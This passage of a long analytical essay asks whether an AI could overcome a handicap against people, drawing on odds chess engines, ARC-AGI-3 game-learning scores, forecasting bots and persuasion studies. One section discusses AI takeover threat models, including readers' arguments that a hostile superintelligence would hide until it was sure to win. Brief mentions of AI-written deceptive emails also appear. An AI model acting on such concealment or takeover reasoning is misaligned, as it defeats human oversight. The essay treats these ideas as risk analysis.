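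Suppose an engine is a queen down and has two possible moves. The first offers a trade of rooks, after which the opponent keeps a winning position 99 times in 100. After the second, only one reply keeps the win, and the opponent finds it three times in four. The first formula gives both moves the value −1, because a perfect opponent wins either way, but the second formula gives the second move a higher value. If the engine can play ten moves of the second kind in a game, the opponent keeps the win through all ten only about 6% of the time, compared with about 90% for ten moves of the first kind.

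In practice Stockfish can't calculate to the end of the game, so it estimates how far behind it is and chooses the move that leaves it least far behind after the best reply, even if that move makes the opponent's task easy. Similarly, suppose the owner of the software firm has a loan due on Friday and the buyer could get a low price by waiting. A negotiator who assumes the buyer will play perfectly might as well accept the low price now, but one who knows the buyer is impatient would keep talking.

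During a match between Leela and the grandmaster Awonder Liang, someone on a chess forum asked why a king move that allowed a forced checkmate was better than a move that lost a rook. In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), Kaufman replies that giving up the rook is like resigning, but even a grandmaster might miss the checkmate, which required a sacrifice that nothing hinted at. He says that when two moves are equally good against perfect play, the better one "is the one that maximizes your expected result".

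This is why Leela avoids trades, even if that means retreating a piece to a worse square, and chooses strange pawn structures that people have rarely played against. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this approach to rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random can't lose in the long run, but also can't profit from an opponent who always throws rock. Switching to paper beats that opponent every time, but leaves the player vulnerable to scissors. The adversary that beat KataGo also gained its advantage by predicting KataGo's replies, although it played Go badly enough to lose to amateurs.

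Chess players disagree about how much Leela's success depends on human weaknesses. One forum member argued that Leela plays the trickiest move instead of the strongest, which works well against people but probably less well against other engines. Kaufman disagrees, because the side with less material should avoid even trades against any opponent. Trailing 8 points to 9 is better than trailing 4 to 5. He says Leela's odds networks do far better than normal engines against programs trained to imitate people, and somewhat better against traditional engines. People do seem unusually vulnerable, though, since *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) compared engines and people rated about 1500 and found that the people were less reliable at turning an advantage into a win.

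### When more search makes play worse

If an engine assumes that its opponent will reply perfectly, a longer search can make it worse at giving odds. Leela searches like AlphaZero, exploring lines of play one at a time and spending more time on moves that turn out well for the side making them. As the search grows, Leela finds better moves for both sides, so its simulated opponent also gets stronger. After a short search, Leela may favor a trap because the simulated opponent falls into it. After a longer search, it finds the refutation and rejects the trap, even though a person would probably have missed the refutation.

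Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, found a simple way around this. Leela's search for its own moves works as before. For each position in which the opponent has to move, Leela explores normally until it has made a fixed number of visits, $N$, to that position. It then records how many visits, $n(r)$, each reply $r$ has received. From then on it picks the opponent's reply at random, with probability

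$$P(r)=\frac{n(r)}{N}.$$

Suppose $N$ is 10, and six of the first ten visits went to capturing a pawn. Further search then shows that the capture loses a queen. An ordinary search would almost stop considering the capture. With Joshi's method, the imaginary opponent still takes the pawn 60% of the time, however long the search runs, so Leela's evaluation still gives the trap a good chance of working.

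Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

Increasing the search from 800 positions to 20,000 lowered the win rate from 35% to 25% with ordinary search, but raised it from 58% to 82% with search-contempt. If we treat these percentages as expected scores, search-contempt added about 160 rating points at 800 positions and about 450 at 20,000. Joshi reports a gain of about 150 points against people online.

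The best amount of ordinary search also rose as the handicap shrank, from about 800 positions per move at queen odds to 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. This makes sense because assuming good replies from the opponent hurts Leela less when the handicap is smaller.

The new method can also choose bad moves. Joshi shows a level position from a normal game where ordinary search chose a sound rook move, but search-contempt, with $N$ set to 5, chose a pawn move because the resulting position looked slightly favorable at first glance. A deeper search valued that position at −0.82, which is close to a certain loss, so an opponent who saw further than Leela's search assumed would have won.

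Leela can also make mistakes by overestimating its opponent. In Jerusalem it played as if its opponents were strong enough to score 50% with an extra rook, so it allowed early draws by repetition when the opening had gone badly. Weaker players accepted these draws, although Leela might well have beaten them if the games had continued. Its performance rating was 2417 against titled players, about 100 points higher than against the whole field.

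A short search is only a rough model of a person. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found that versions of Stockfish limited to different search depths could match people's overall results without making the same moves. Programs designed to predict human moves have since become much better. Buffett (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, tested three of them on 30,000 positions from games played in September 2026. Two of them account for each player's remaining time, and his own program, like people, makes more mistakes when time is short. An odds engine could use a model like this to choose different traps for different opponents, so Leela's results can probably be improved on.

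### Time to think

Most of these matches were very fast, and critics doubt that they prove much. Christopher Whittington, who has written chess programs since 1980, complained that blitz makes it too easy to blunder and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), Kaufman answers that few titled players will play long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in them. He agrees that Leela's performance would fall by several hundred rating points in longer games.

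In blitz games at rook odds against members of the world's top 50, Leela performed at a rating of 2909. In the Jerusalem tournament, where the players had 90 minutes each, it performed at 2321. Leela Chess Zero concludes that the extra time was worth about 600 points to the human side, slightly more than the 500 or so that people usually gain in normal chess. It estimates that in slow games an International Master (rated about 2400) would break even with Leela at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster (about 2600) at knight odds.

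An early version of Leela also did better in faster games. According to *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, it played about 180 bullet games without a knight against strong opponents, drew two and won the rest. In games with at least five minutes per player, it was only about as strong as a grandmaster rated 2630.

Extra thinking time probably doesn't fully explain why titotal won so easily with an extra queen. A player needs to be close to International Master strength to break even with Leela in blitz at queen odds. If extra time is worth 600 points at queen odds too, a player with plenty of time would need a rating of about 1800. titotal was about 700 points below that, yet he won nine games out of ten against Stockfish. This rough calculation suggests that most of the difference came from how the two engines play. When titotal let Stockfish think for longer, he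 still won easily.

His experiment therefore partly measured Stockfish's method. Starting without a queen is almost certainly a loss against perfect play, but a strong engine can often still beat people that way. A bare king against a king and queen is different, because even a beginner can learn the winning technique in an afternoon. Whether a lost position is hopeless in practice depends on how hard it is for the particular opponent to win it in the time available.

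### From chess to real conflicts

The trained engines' results don't refute titotal's main claim. Xiong beat Leela, five players in Jerusalem did so with an extra rook, and nobody suggests that any program could win with only its king and pawns. But the results show that people are poor judges of how large a handicap a machine can overcome. According to Leela Chess Zero, for decades everybody thought a master with an extra rook would obviously beat a computer in a slow game. Hoel's confidence about the 30-second delay in StarCraft deserves similar suspicion, since he doesn't consider how a machine might play if trained to start late.

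The comparison with war or politics is much weaker. titotal himself lists real-world features that favor the more intelligent side, including secrets, new technology, betrayal and a far larger choice of strategies. But if people discovered a hostile AI early, it might face all the world's armies while still depending on people for electricity and computers. He notes that intelligence would be of little help against a missile heading for the AI's servers.

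Several readers of titotal's essay objected to the words "discovered early". They argued that a superintelligence would hide until it was sure to win rather than reveal itself when it was weakest. One of Hoel's readers thought people might hand over control voluntarily because an AI made better decisions. In chess neither side can add pieces before the game begins, but the real contest has no fixed board or starting position. These objections are good reasons to doubt that people would keep their advantage, but they don't show that an AI could win without first removing it.

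Speed is another difference between chess and real conflict. Chess players take turns, so a machine that thinks in a second still has to wait for its opponent. In a conflict, it could act again while people were deciding how to respond. A crisis that lasted a few minutes would resemble blitz, in which Leela does best, while one that lasted months would give people time to check their decisions.

Leela also had plenty of practice. Joshi says its odds networks learned from about 200,000 special training games, and Kaufman reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the different versions had played more than a million games on Lichess by December 2025. An AI would have a vast amount of data about how people negotiate, vote and make mistakes. But it couldn't practise a takeover hundreds of thousands of times against realistic opponents, and a failed attempt would warn its opponents.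 Its ability to model people's errors in an unprecedented situation is much harder to guess than Leela's ability to model them in chess.

titotal adds that a less intelligent AI under human control might defeat a more intelligent one that has fewer resources. Chess players take this possibility seriously enough to ban it. Leela Chess Zero would have withheld the $300 from anyone suspected of using an engine, since even a weaker engine makes far fewer mistakes than a person and could exploit the extra pieces. Outside chess, people would first need an AI that they could trust to play for their side.

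## Experiments with games whose rules the player is not told

Leela had the rules of chess built in, but the hidden-rules part of the argument is about a player who has to discover the rules as well as play by them. Discovering rules and planning with known rules are separate abilities, and doing both in only a few tries is harder than either. Programs have acquired these abilities at different times and to different degrees.

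### A program that learned the rules by playing

AlphaZero could look ahead in chess because its programmers had given it the rules. Its successor MuZero, also from DeepMind, had to learn them. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three neural networks that work together:

- The first converts the board, or the latest pictures from a video game, into a list of numbers.
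- The second takes that list and a possible move, and produces a new list and the points the move should earn. By repeating this step, MuZero looks several moves ahead without touching the real game.
- The third estimates, from any such list, how well the game will turn out and which moves are worth considering.

Training adjusts all three networks together so that their predictions over the next five moves better match the points and results that followed and the moves that a search recommended. The numbers don't have to describe the board, so MuZero can ignore anything that makes no difference to the result. The game supplied the legal moves in the current position, though not in imagined ones. It also reported every win, draw and loss, so MuZero had to discover how the game worked but not what counted as winning.

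MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari video games, its median score was about 20 times as far above random play as a human tester's. But it played more than a million games of each board game and trained on 20 billion frames of each Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A version that repeatedly reanalyzed its old games used only 200 million frames of each Atari game, or about 39 days of play, and its median score was still seven times the human level.

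In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, MuZero scored zero and the human tester scored 4,753. The player has to climb down ladders, get past a skull and fetch a key before earning any points. Someone pressing buttons at random almost never does all that, so the score gave MuZero almost no guidance. People do better partly because they already recognize ladders and keys.

MuZero also shows how mistakes about the rules limit the value of search. In Go, it could search for 100 times as long as in training and still do as well as a program with perfect rules. On the Atari games, more search stopped helping at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this was perhaps because MuZero's model of those games was less accurate. A player with slightly wrong rules makes a further error at each imagined step, so a long search may find the best plan for a game that differs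 from the real one.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can learn a game it has never seen before. It consists of 135 puzzle games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and chooses an action, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. The instructions to AI models begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." As *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains, nobody tells the player what the objects represent, what the actions do or how to complete a level.

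The designers tried to make the games depend only on ideas that everybody has. According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), objects may collide, fall or pursue goals, but the games use no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. Each game's first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

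In a 2025 preview, ARC Prize found that random search could beat some of the early games. The winner of the preview competition scored 12.58% with a program that learned which actions changed the picture and kept trying them. The designers then made guessing less useful by setting a limit that random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, with some exceptions for opening levels.

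One of the public games, tu93, resembles a maze. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra learned it in a version of the test that let the model write and run programs. Astra first worked out how to move and wrote a program to find routes through the maze. It then added rules for fighting guards. Other enemies patrol and can block a clear path a few turns later, so Astra wrote another program to predict their positions. It also compared its predictions with what appeared on the screen, which would reveal any rule it had got wrong. Thirteen people tried tu93 without programming tools, and nine finished all nine levels.

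### Measuring how quickly a player learns

A player who completes a level in $a$ actions receives a score of

$$S=\min\!\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right),$$

where $h$ is the median number of actions among people who completed the level on their first attempt at the game. If $h$ is 10, an AI that takes 20 actions scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. Thinking is free, because only actions that affect the game count. The test therefore measures how few tries a player needs, however long it thinks between them.

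People often fail to finish these games, although ARC Prize says they can solve 100% of them. The 100% means that at least two people, out of about ten, finished each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The baseline for each level also leaves out everyone who failed that level.

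A forum user called momom2 complained that this method guarantees high human scores, penalizes slightly slower play and can't measure superhuman play. These are fair objections to the launch announcement, which compared people at 100% with AI below 1%. A typical person would not have scored 100%. But setting the baseline above typical human performance makes it more impressive when a machine beats it.

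### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

Scores depend heavily on the software that connects a model to the game. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. Since September, ARC Prize has also reported results from a second setup, which preserves the model's private reasoning from earlier turns and condenses the record when it gets too long.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With earlier reasoning kept |
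|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The dates come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the latest standard scores come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (Paktechstan, 2026). All the scores are for games that ARC Prize keeps private.

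The TNW article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. Even in the standard setup, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months.

Much of the earlier difficulty came from forgetting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of the game cd82 once it could keep its earlier reasoning. In the standard setup, no leading model had got past the first level. A player who can't remember why she ruled something out has to rule it out again. A lack of memory therefore limits search, and in this case two settings removed much of that limit.

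With its reasoning kept, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it learned to win. But Astra's best run cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

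Using half as many actions is a much smaller advantage than Stockfish has at chess, but these games don't allow as large an advantage as chess does. Even a player who knows all the rules needs a minimum number of moves to finish a level, and there is usually no opponent to exploit a small mistake.

### Telling rule-finding from planning

A player can fail a level because it hasn't found the rules or because it can't plan well enough to use them. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) attributes failure to the first cause. Its agent completed 143 of the 183 public levels, and on those it used a median of 77% as many actions as people did. ARC Prize likewise says leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. But the levels the agent completed may have been the easiest to plan, so its efficiency on them doesn't show that it could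 have planned well on the other 40.

Other researchers have tested planning alone by telling the player the rules. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025), Verma and colleagues had a language model invent new games and write them as programs. They trained an opponent for each game by self-play, then gave other language models the rules and had them play against it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won only 7% to 9% of their games. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, won 31% to 36%. Knowing the rules evidently did not make up for never having practised the games, as their opponents had. All these models are now far out of date.

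*Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (2025), by Warrier and colleagues, comes closer to testing rule-finding alone. Players explored 43 small grid worlds with no goal and no score. Afterwards they had to fill in a hidden part of a scene, reach a target or notice that a rule had changed. A player who had only found a winning sequence by luck would have done badly on these tasks. The 517 human participants did better than three leading models of the time, and extra computing power helped the models in only some of the worlds.

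Poor perception can also look like failure to find the rules. *DiG-bench* (2026), another test of discovery in games, includes an experiment with five ARC-AGI-3 games rewritten as short text strings. In this format, people were no longer more efficient than the models. That suggests part of their original advantage came from seeing shapes on a grid, although the rewriting also changed some of the puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception was not the obstacle, because extra software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game. But this software let the model examine its past observations with code, which could also have made up for poor perception.

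The best open systems save actions by testing their ideas on old evidence first. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* describes one called Retrodict, which records every frame and requires a proposed rule to reproduce the recorded history before the agent takes another action. For example, a player who suspects that pressing "up" also moves the red block left may be able to check this in 20 frames she has already seen. Frieder's agent, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. It scored 75.56% on a public competition leaderboard, running offline on a single graphics processor. Frieder attributes the score to many design choices rather than one decisive idea.

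### Poker, Stratego and Diplomacy

The games in ARC-AGI-3 have deterministic rules, as ARC Prize notes, and no human opponents. Other researchers have studied games with hidden information and opponents, but their programs were given the rules and a lot of practice.

Poker players have to worry about what their own moves reveal. Suppose the pot is $100 and a player bets another $100. Her opponent must risk $100 to win $200. If she never bluffs, he should fold every hand that can't beat a strong one. If exactly a third of her bets are bluffs, he breaks even by calling with a hand that beats only bluffs, since

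$$\tfrac13\times 200-\tfrac23\times 100=0,$$

and he can't exploit her by calling or by folding. Poker programs look for balanced strategies of this kind. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a perfectly balanced strategy can't lose on average. With more players there is no such guarantee.

Libratus used this approach to beat professionals one at a time, and its successor Pluribus played six-player poker. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm report 10,000 hands in which Pluribus faced five professionals at once. It won about five big blinds per 100 hands, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. Even after a correction for luck, the standard error was about half that. Chance makes skill much harder to measure in poker than in chess. Pluribus's main training, against copies of itself, took eight days on one server,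 which would have cost about $150 to rent. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that MuZero's method does not directly address games like poker.

In Stratego, each side arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the other side can't see. DeepMind's DeepNash trained on about 5.5 billion games against itself, and in 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games on a popular website. Sokota and colleagues (2025) still considered it weaker than the top human players. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* reports their own program, which played far above human level and cost only a few thousand dollars to train. Better methods had made up for a much smaller budget, so DeepNash's own weaknesses partly explained what had looked like a limit set by hidden information.

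Diplomacy is harder to master by self-play. Seven players negotiate in private, then all move at once, and nobody has to keep a promise. A program that practises only with copies of itself may learn customs that people don't share, and so play badly with them. Meta's Cicero therefore learned from more than 125,000 games between people, about 40,000 of which included their messages. In 40 online games in 2022, it averaged 25.8% of the available points, more than twice its human opponents' average, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

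That is very good play, but far short of an 800-point lead. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) found that Cicero won mostly through tactics and was weaker than people at deception and persuasion. Language models have improved a lot since then, so Cicero is poor evidence of what AI can do at Diplomacy now. It does show that calculating good moves and winning people's cooperation are separate skills, and that self-play teaches move calculation much more readily.

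### Rules that people can find

A superintelligence would need only planning to beat us under rules that we all know. To win by rules that people don't know, as in Yudkowsky's fourth premise, it would also have to find those rules, and in few tries if it couldn't rehearse against us. ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence so far that machines can both plan and find unknown rules in few tries. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on it rules out the claim that AI can learn an unfamiliar game only by practicing it for years.

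The models may have practised on similar games, though. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3, while solving puzzles from the previous test in the series, used that test's color code even though the instructions hadn't mentioned it. Its developers had evidently trained it on a lot of such material, deliberately or not. The private ARC-AGI-3 games differ from the public ones to make such training less useful, but a company could still train a model on thousands of invented games that resemble them. People also bring a lifetime of experience to the test, so the comparison still has some value. But a model that needs few tries at a puzzle game might need many more in a field unlike anything in its training.

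How the designers chose the games matters more. They revised or left out any game that fewer than two of the ten or so people who tried it could finish, and they limited each attempt to 30 minutes. The test therefore contains no rules that are beyond ordinary people, which are the kind the air conditioner example is about. Astra finds rules that people can find, in about half as many actions, but this is weak evidence of whether it could find rules that nobody has found. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas, but its designers will still have to recognize a good answer.

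ARC-AGI-3 games also give unusually good feedback. The player immediately sees the effect of every action, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and a player who gets stuck can restart the level. By contrast, a medical researcher may wait years for the result of one trial, and the next patient may react differently. The owner of the software firm can't try again and doesn't get honest answers from the buyer.

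## Forecasting, persuasion and other real decisions

In their Knight Columbia essay of April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at geopolitical forecasting or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both skills matter to the argument from games because a superintelligence trying to beat people at politics or business would often need to predict what they will do or persuade them to do something else.

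Narayanan and Kapoor didn't say how large a lead would be meaningful, but a lead that comes only from people's poor calibration shouldn't count for much. Suppose events that a forecaster gives an 80% chance happen 90% of the time. Changing her 80s to 90s in a spreadsheet corrects this, so an AI that beat her only for this reason wouldn't have found anything she had missed. Their prediction about forecasting fails if AI keeps a clear lead over teams of professionals after such corrections, on enough questions to rule out luck.

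A test of persuasion needs participants who stand to lose something. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the experiments in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, where some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others could give a £20 bonus to charity, but people often do that without an AI persuading them. The test also has to compare AI with trained human persuaders, because the prediction is about which of them persuades better.

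### Bots against professional forecasters

The forecasting website Metaculus has compared AI programs, or bots, with professional forecasters since 2024. In spring 2026, Metaculus gave 173 bots 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It then combined the professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another. On a yes-or-no question, a team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities.

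If the bot team gave a probability of $p$ to what happened and the professionals gave it $q$, the bot team's score on a yes-or-no question is

$$100\,\ln\frac{p}{q}.$$

An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to what happened than the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the scores for every season so far:

| Season | Bot team's average score |
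|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals have beaten the bots every time, but their latest lead is tiny. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

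Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone. AFP (2026) reports in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems took the top two places in September, the first time an AI had won. In July, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning that Cup at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written while a bot was leading the summer Cup. He works with Preseen, which makes forecasting bots.

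A single Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. One of Preseen's bots came third in the spring Cup and was 40th partway through the summer one. A high rank also means less than it seems to, because most entrants answer few of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. It also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

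### A second comparison, with older human forecasts

ForecastBench, a test from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses computer-generated questions based on public data and questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. On the market questions, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

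The superforecasters made those forecasts in 2024, and because they answered different questions, the institute has to adjust statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that they worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is directly relevant because the prediction was about teams. It cites research showing that teams that discuss questions do better than individuals.

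Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the current market price, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that by August, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the prices they were shown, though Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. A forecaster who repeats the price would therefore look about as good as a superforecaster on these questions.

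The Metaculus comparison is better evidence because its human forecasts are recent and the bots couldn't see them. By either measure, AI has matched or nearly matched professional forecasters but has not yet meaningfully outperformed them.

### Reaching the human level or passing through it

The forecasting prediction has held so far, but that doesn't show that people are close to the limit set by chance. If they are, AI should rise to about the professionals' level and stay there, but if people have much room to improve, AI should pass the professionals and keep getting better. In either case, the score should be near zero when AI catches up.

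Scott Alexander considers the forecasting prediction a good test of whether the human level is special. He expects a fair idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people.

Daniel Reeves disagrees in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. He and his co-authors once studied forecasts of sports results and box-office takings, and found that prediction markets had errors only 3% to 6% smaller than those of very simple statistical models. A simple model of a football game needs little more than each team's record and which team is at home, and hardly any of the other information people use improved it. Reeves thinks most of what we want to predict is like this, so he expects AI to become only slightly better at forecasting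 than the best people in the next few years.

Sport is unusually hard to forecast, as Alexander points out, because leagues try to make it unpredictable, using salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. In Reeves's football data, the best forecasts had an average squared error of about 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. On Metaculus, the professionals' error was about 0.12, so the irreducible error on those questions, given public information, can't be more than that, but it could be much less.

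Alexander tries to use analogies to estimate how much less. If AI improved on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, then on questions where a market stands at 50%, it would assign an average probability of 54% to the actual outcome. If it improved by as much as one of the best teams of forecasters has improved on ordinary professionals, the figure would be 56%. He gets 62% from an analogy with chess, based on how many pawns the best programs can give a top player as a handicap.

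These gains are larger than they sound. Suppose a well-calibrated AI divides the market's 50% questions equally into likely ones, to which it gives a probability of $0.5+d$, and unlikely ones, to which it gives $0.5-d$. The average probability it gives to what happens is

$$(0.5+d)^2+(0.5-d)^2=0.5+2d^2.$$

For this to equal 54%, $d$ has to be about 0.14. The AI would then be distinguishing events with a 64% chance from events with a 36% chance, when the market gave them all a 50% chance. If it could buy a contract for 50 cents that pays a dollar when one of the 64% events happens, it would expect to gain 14 cents. For this to equal 62%, it would have to distinguish 74% chances from 26% chances. The squared error on these questions could therefore fall by between 0.02 and 0.06 from the market's 0.25.

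But Alexander's figures are guesses. He says that his arithmetic is rough and that AI helped with much of it. Also, how much prediction markets improved on simple models of football doesn't show how predictable wars are.

### What later scores could show

If headroom is large, the bot team should soon lead by ten or twenty points, since it gained about 20 in roughly a year. Even 99 questions would be enough to detect a lead that large. Detecting a small lead would take many more. The margin of error in the spring comparison was about 3.6 points either way, and Metaculus would need about 1,300 questions to reduce it to one point. The bot team gained one point between spring and summer, which is far too little to show whether progress has slowed.

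A score that stays near zero for several seasons would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it could have other causes. Bots that rely on market prices or other people's published forecasts would stall near the human level even if the best possible forecast were much better. If the professionals began consulting the same AI models, the two teams would improve together, and the gap would stay small even if both could still improve a lot.

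Comparing AI models with one another avoids this second problem. In the spring, Metaculus ran dozens of models with the same instructions. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 8.5 points against the others, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 8.6. Eight months of progress made no visible difference, although the margins of error were more than three points each. Metaculus's own simple bots also dropped out of the top ten for the first time, so much of the recent gain seems to have come from how bot makers use the models. If much stronger models also stop beating older ones at forecasting, that would be good evidence of a limit.

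None of these questions looks far ahead, and most are settled within months. Bright Line Watch, a project in which political scientists monitor American democracy, offers a test closer to the prediction. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts by three AI companies with those of experts and the Metaculus community. But the experts' forecasts cover only six focal events, so the results will be weak evidence of who forecasts better.

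Limited search, in the broad sense, evidently held bots back in 2025, because better programs overcame it in a year on the same kind of questions. Why professional forecasters still make errors is harder to identify. Some errors are due to chance, but others occur because forecasters lack information that other people have. For example, Tesla's managers know roughly how many cars they have delivered before the public does. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* reports that eleven bots using the same model with different ways of searching for news scored about the same, so a better search of public sources may not improve forecasts much. An AI with access to a company's private records could do far better without being any more intelligent.

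AI forecasts matter even if they never get more accurate, because they are fast and cheap. Alexander asked one system how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It answered 7% and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. A second system answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. He estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters for a question like that would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

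### Beating the market

Traders compete with other forecasters, so they can profit without coming close to the best possible forecast. The founder of one forecasting start-up told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander asked whether it could multiply its money by that much again. The founder said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and other people's AIs were now competing for the rest.

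The AI's advantage was partly speed. A skilled person might spend hours finding a mispriced bet and working out the right probability, then correct the price by betting a few thousand dollars. A program can do this in hundreds of markets every week. Small advantages add up when a player can use them often enough, as in the earlier example of a player who wins 52% of even-money bets. These advantages also shrink as rivals improve, regardless of how much of the world is chance.

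Forecasters have less to correct in the prices of heavily traded assets. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test of an AI system on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before a rate cut in September 2025, they put its probability at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. They were right, but anyone who says 100% whenever the market's estimate is 92% will appear to beat the market about 11 times out of 12, even if that estimate is exactly right.

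### Persuading people to act against their interests

Controlled trials have found that AI can change people's minds, often better than other people can. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had participants debate either another person or GPT-4, which was sometimes given personal details about them, such as age and politics. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had AI models argue for a candidate before the 2024 US presidential election. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on hundreds of British political issues in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025).

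Participants in those three trials lost nothing by changing their minds. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, comes closer to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Participants took a quiz and earned more for correct answers, while a chat partner tried to steer them toward a right or a wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant who was paid for succeeding. A 2024 study by Fred Heiding and colleagues had both human experts and AI write deceptive emails to particular people and counted how many recipients clicked on the link.

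| Trial | Participants | Human rivals | Result | Cost of being persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Other participants | AI with personal details was more persuasive in 64% of comparisons without a tie | None |
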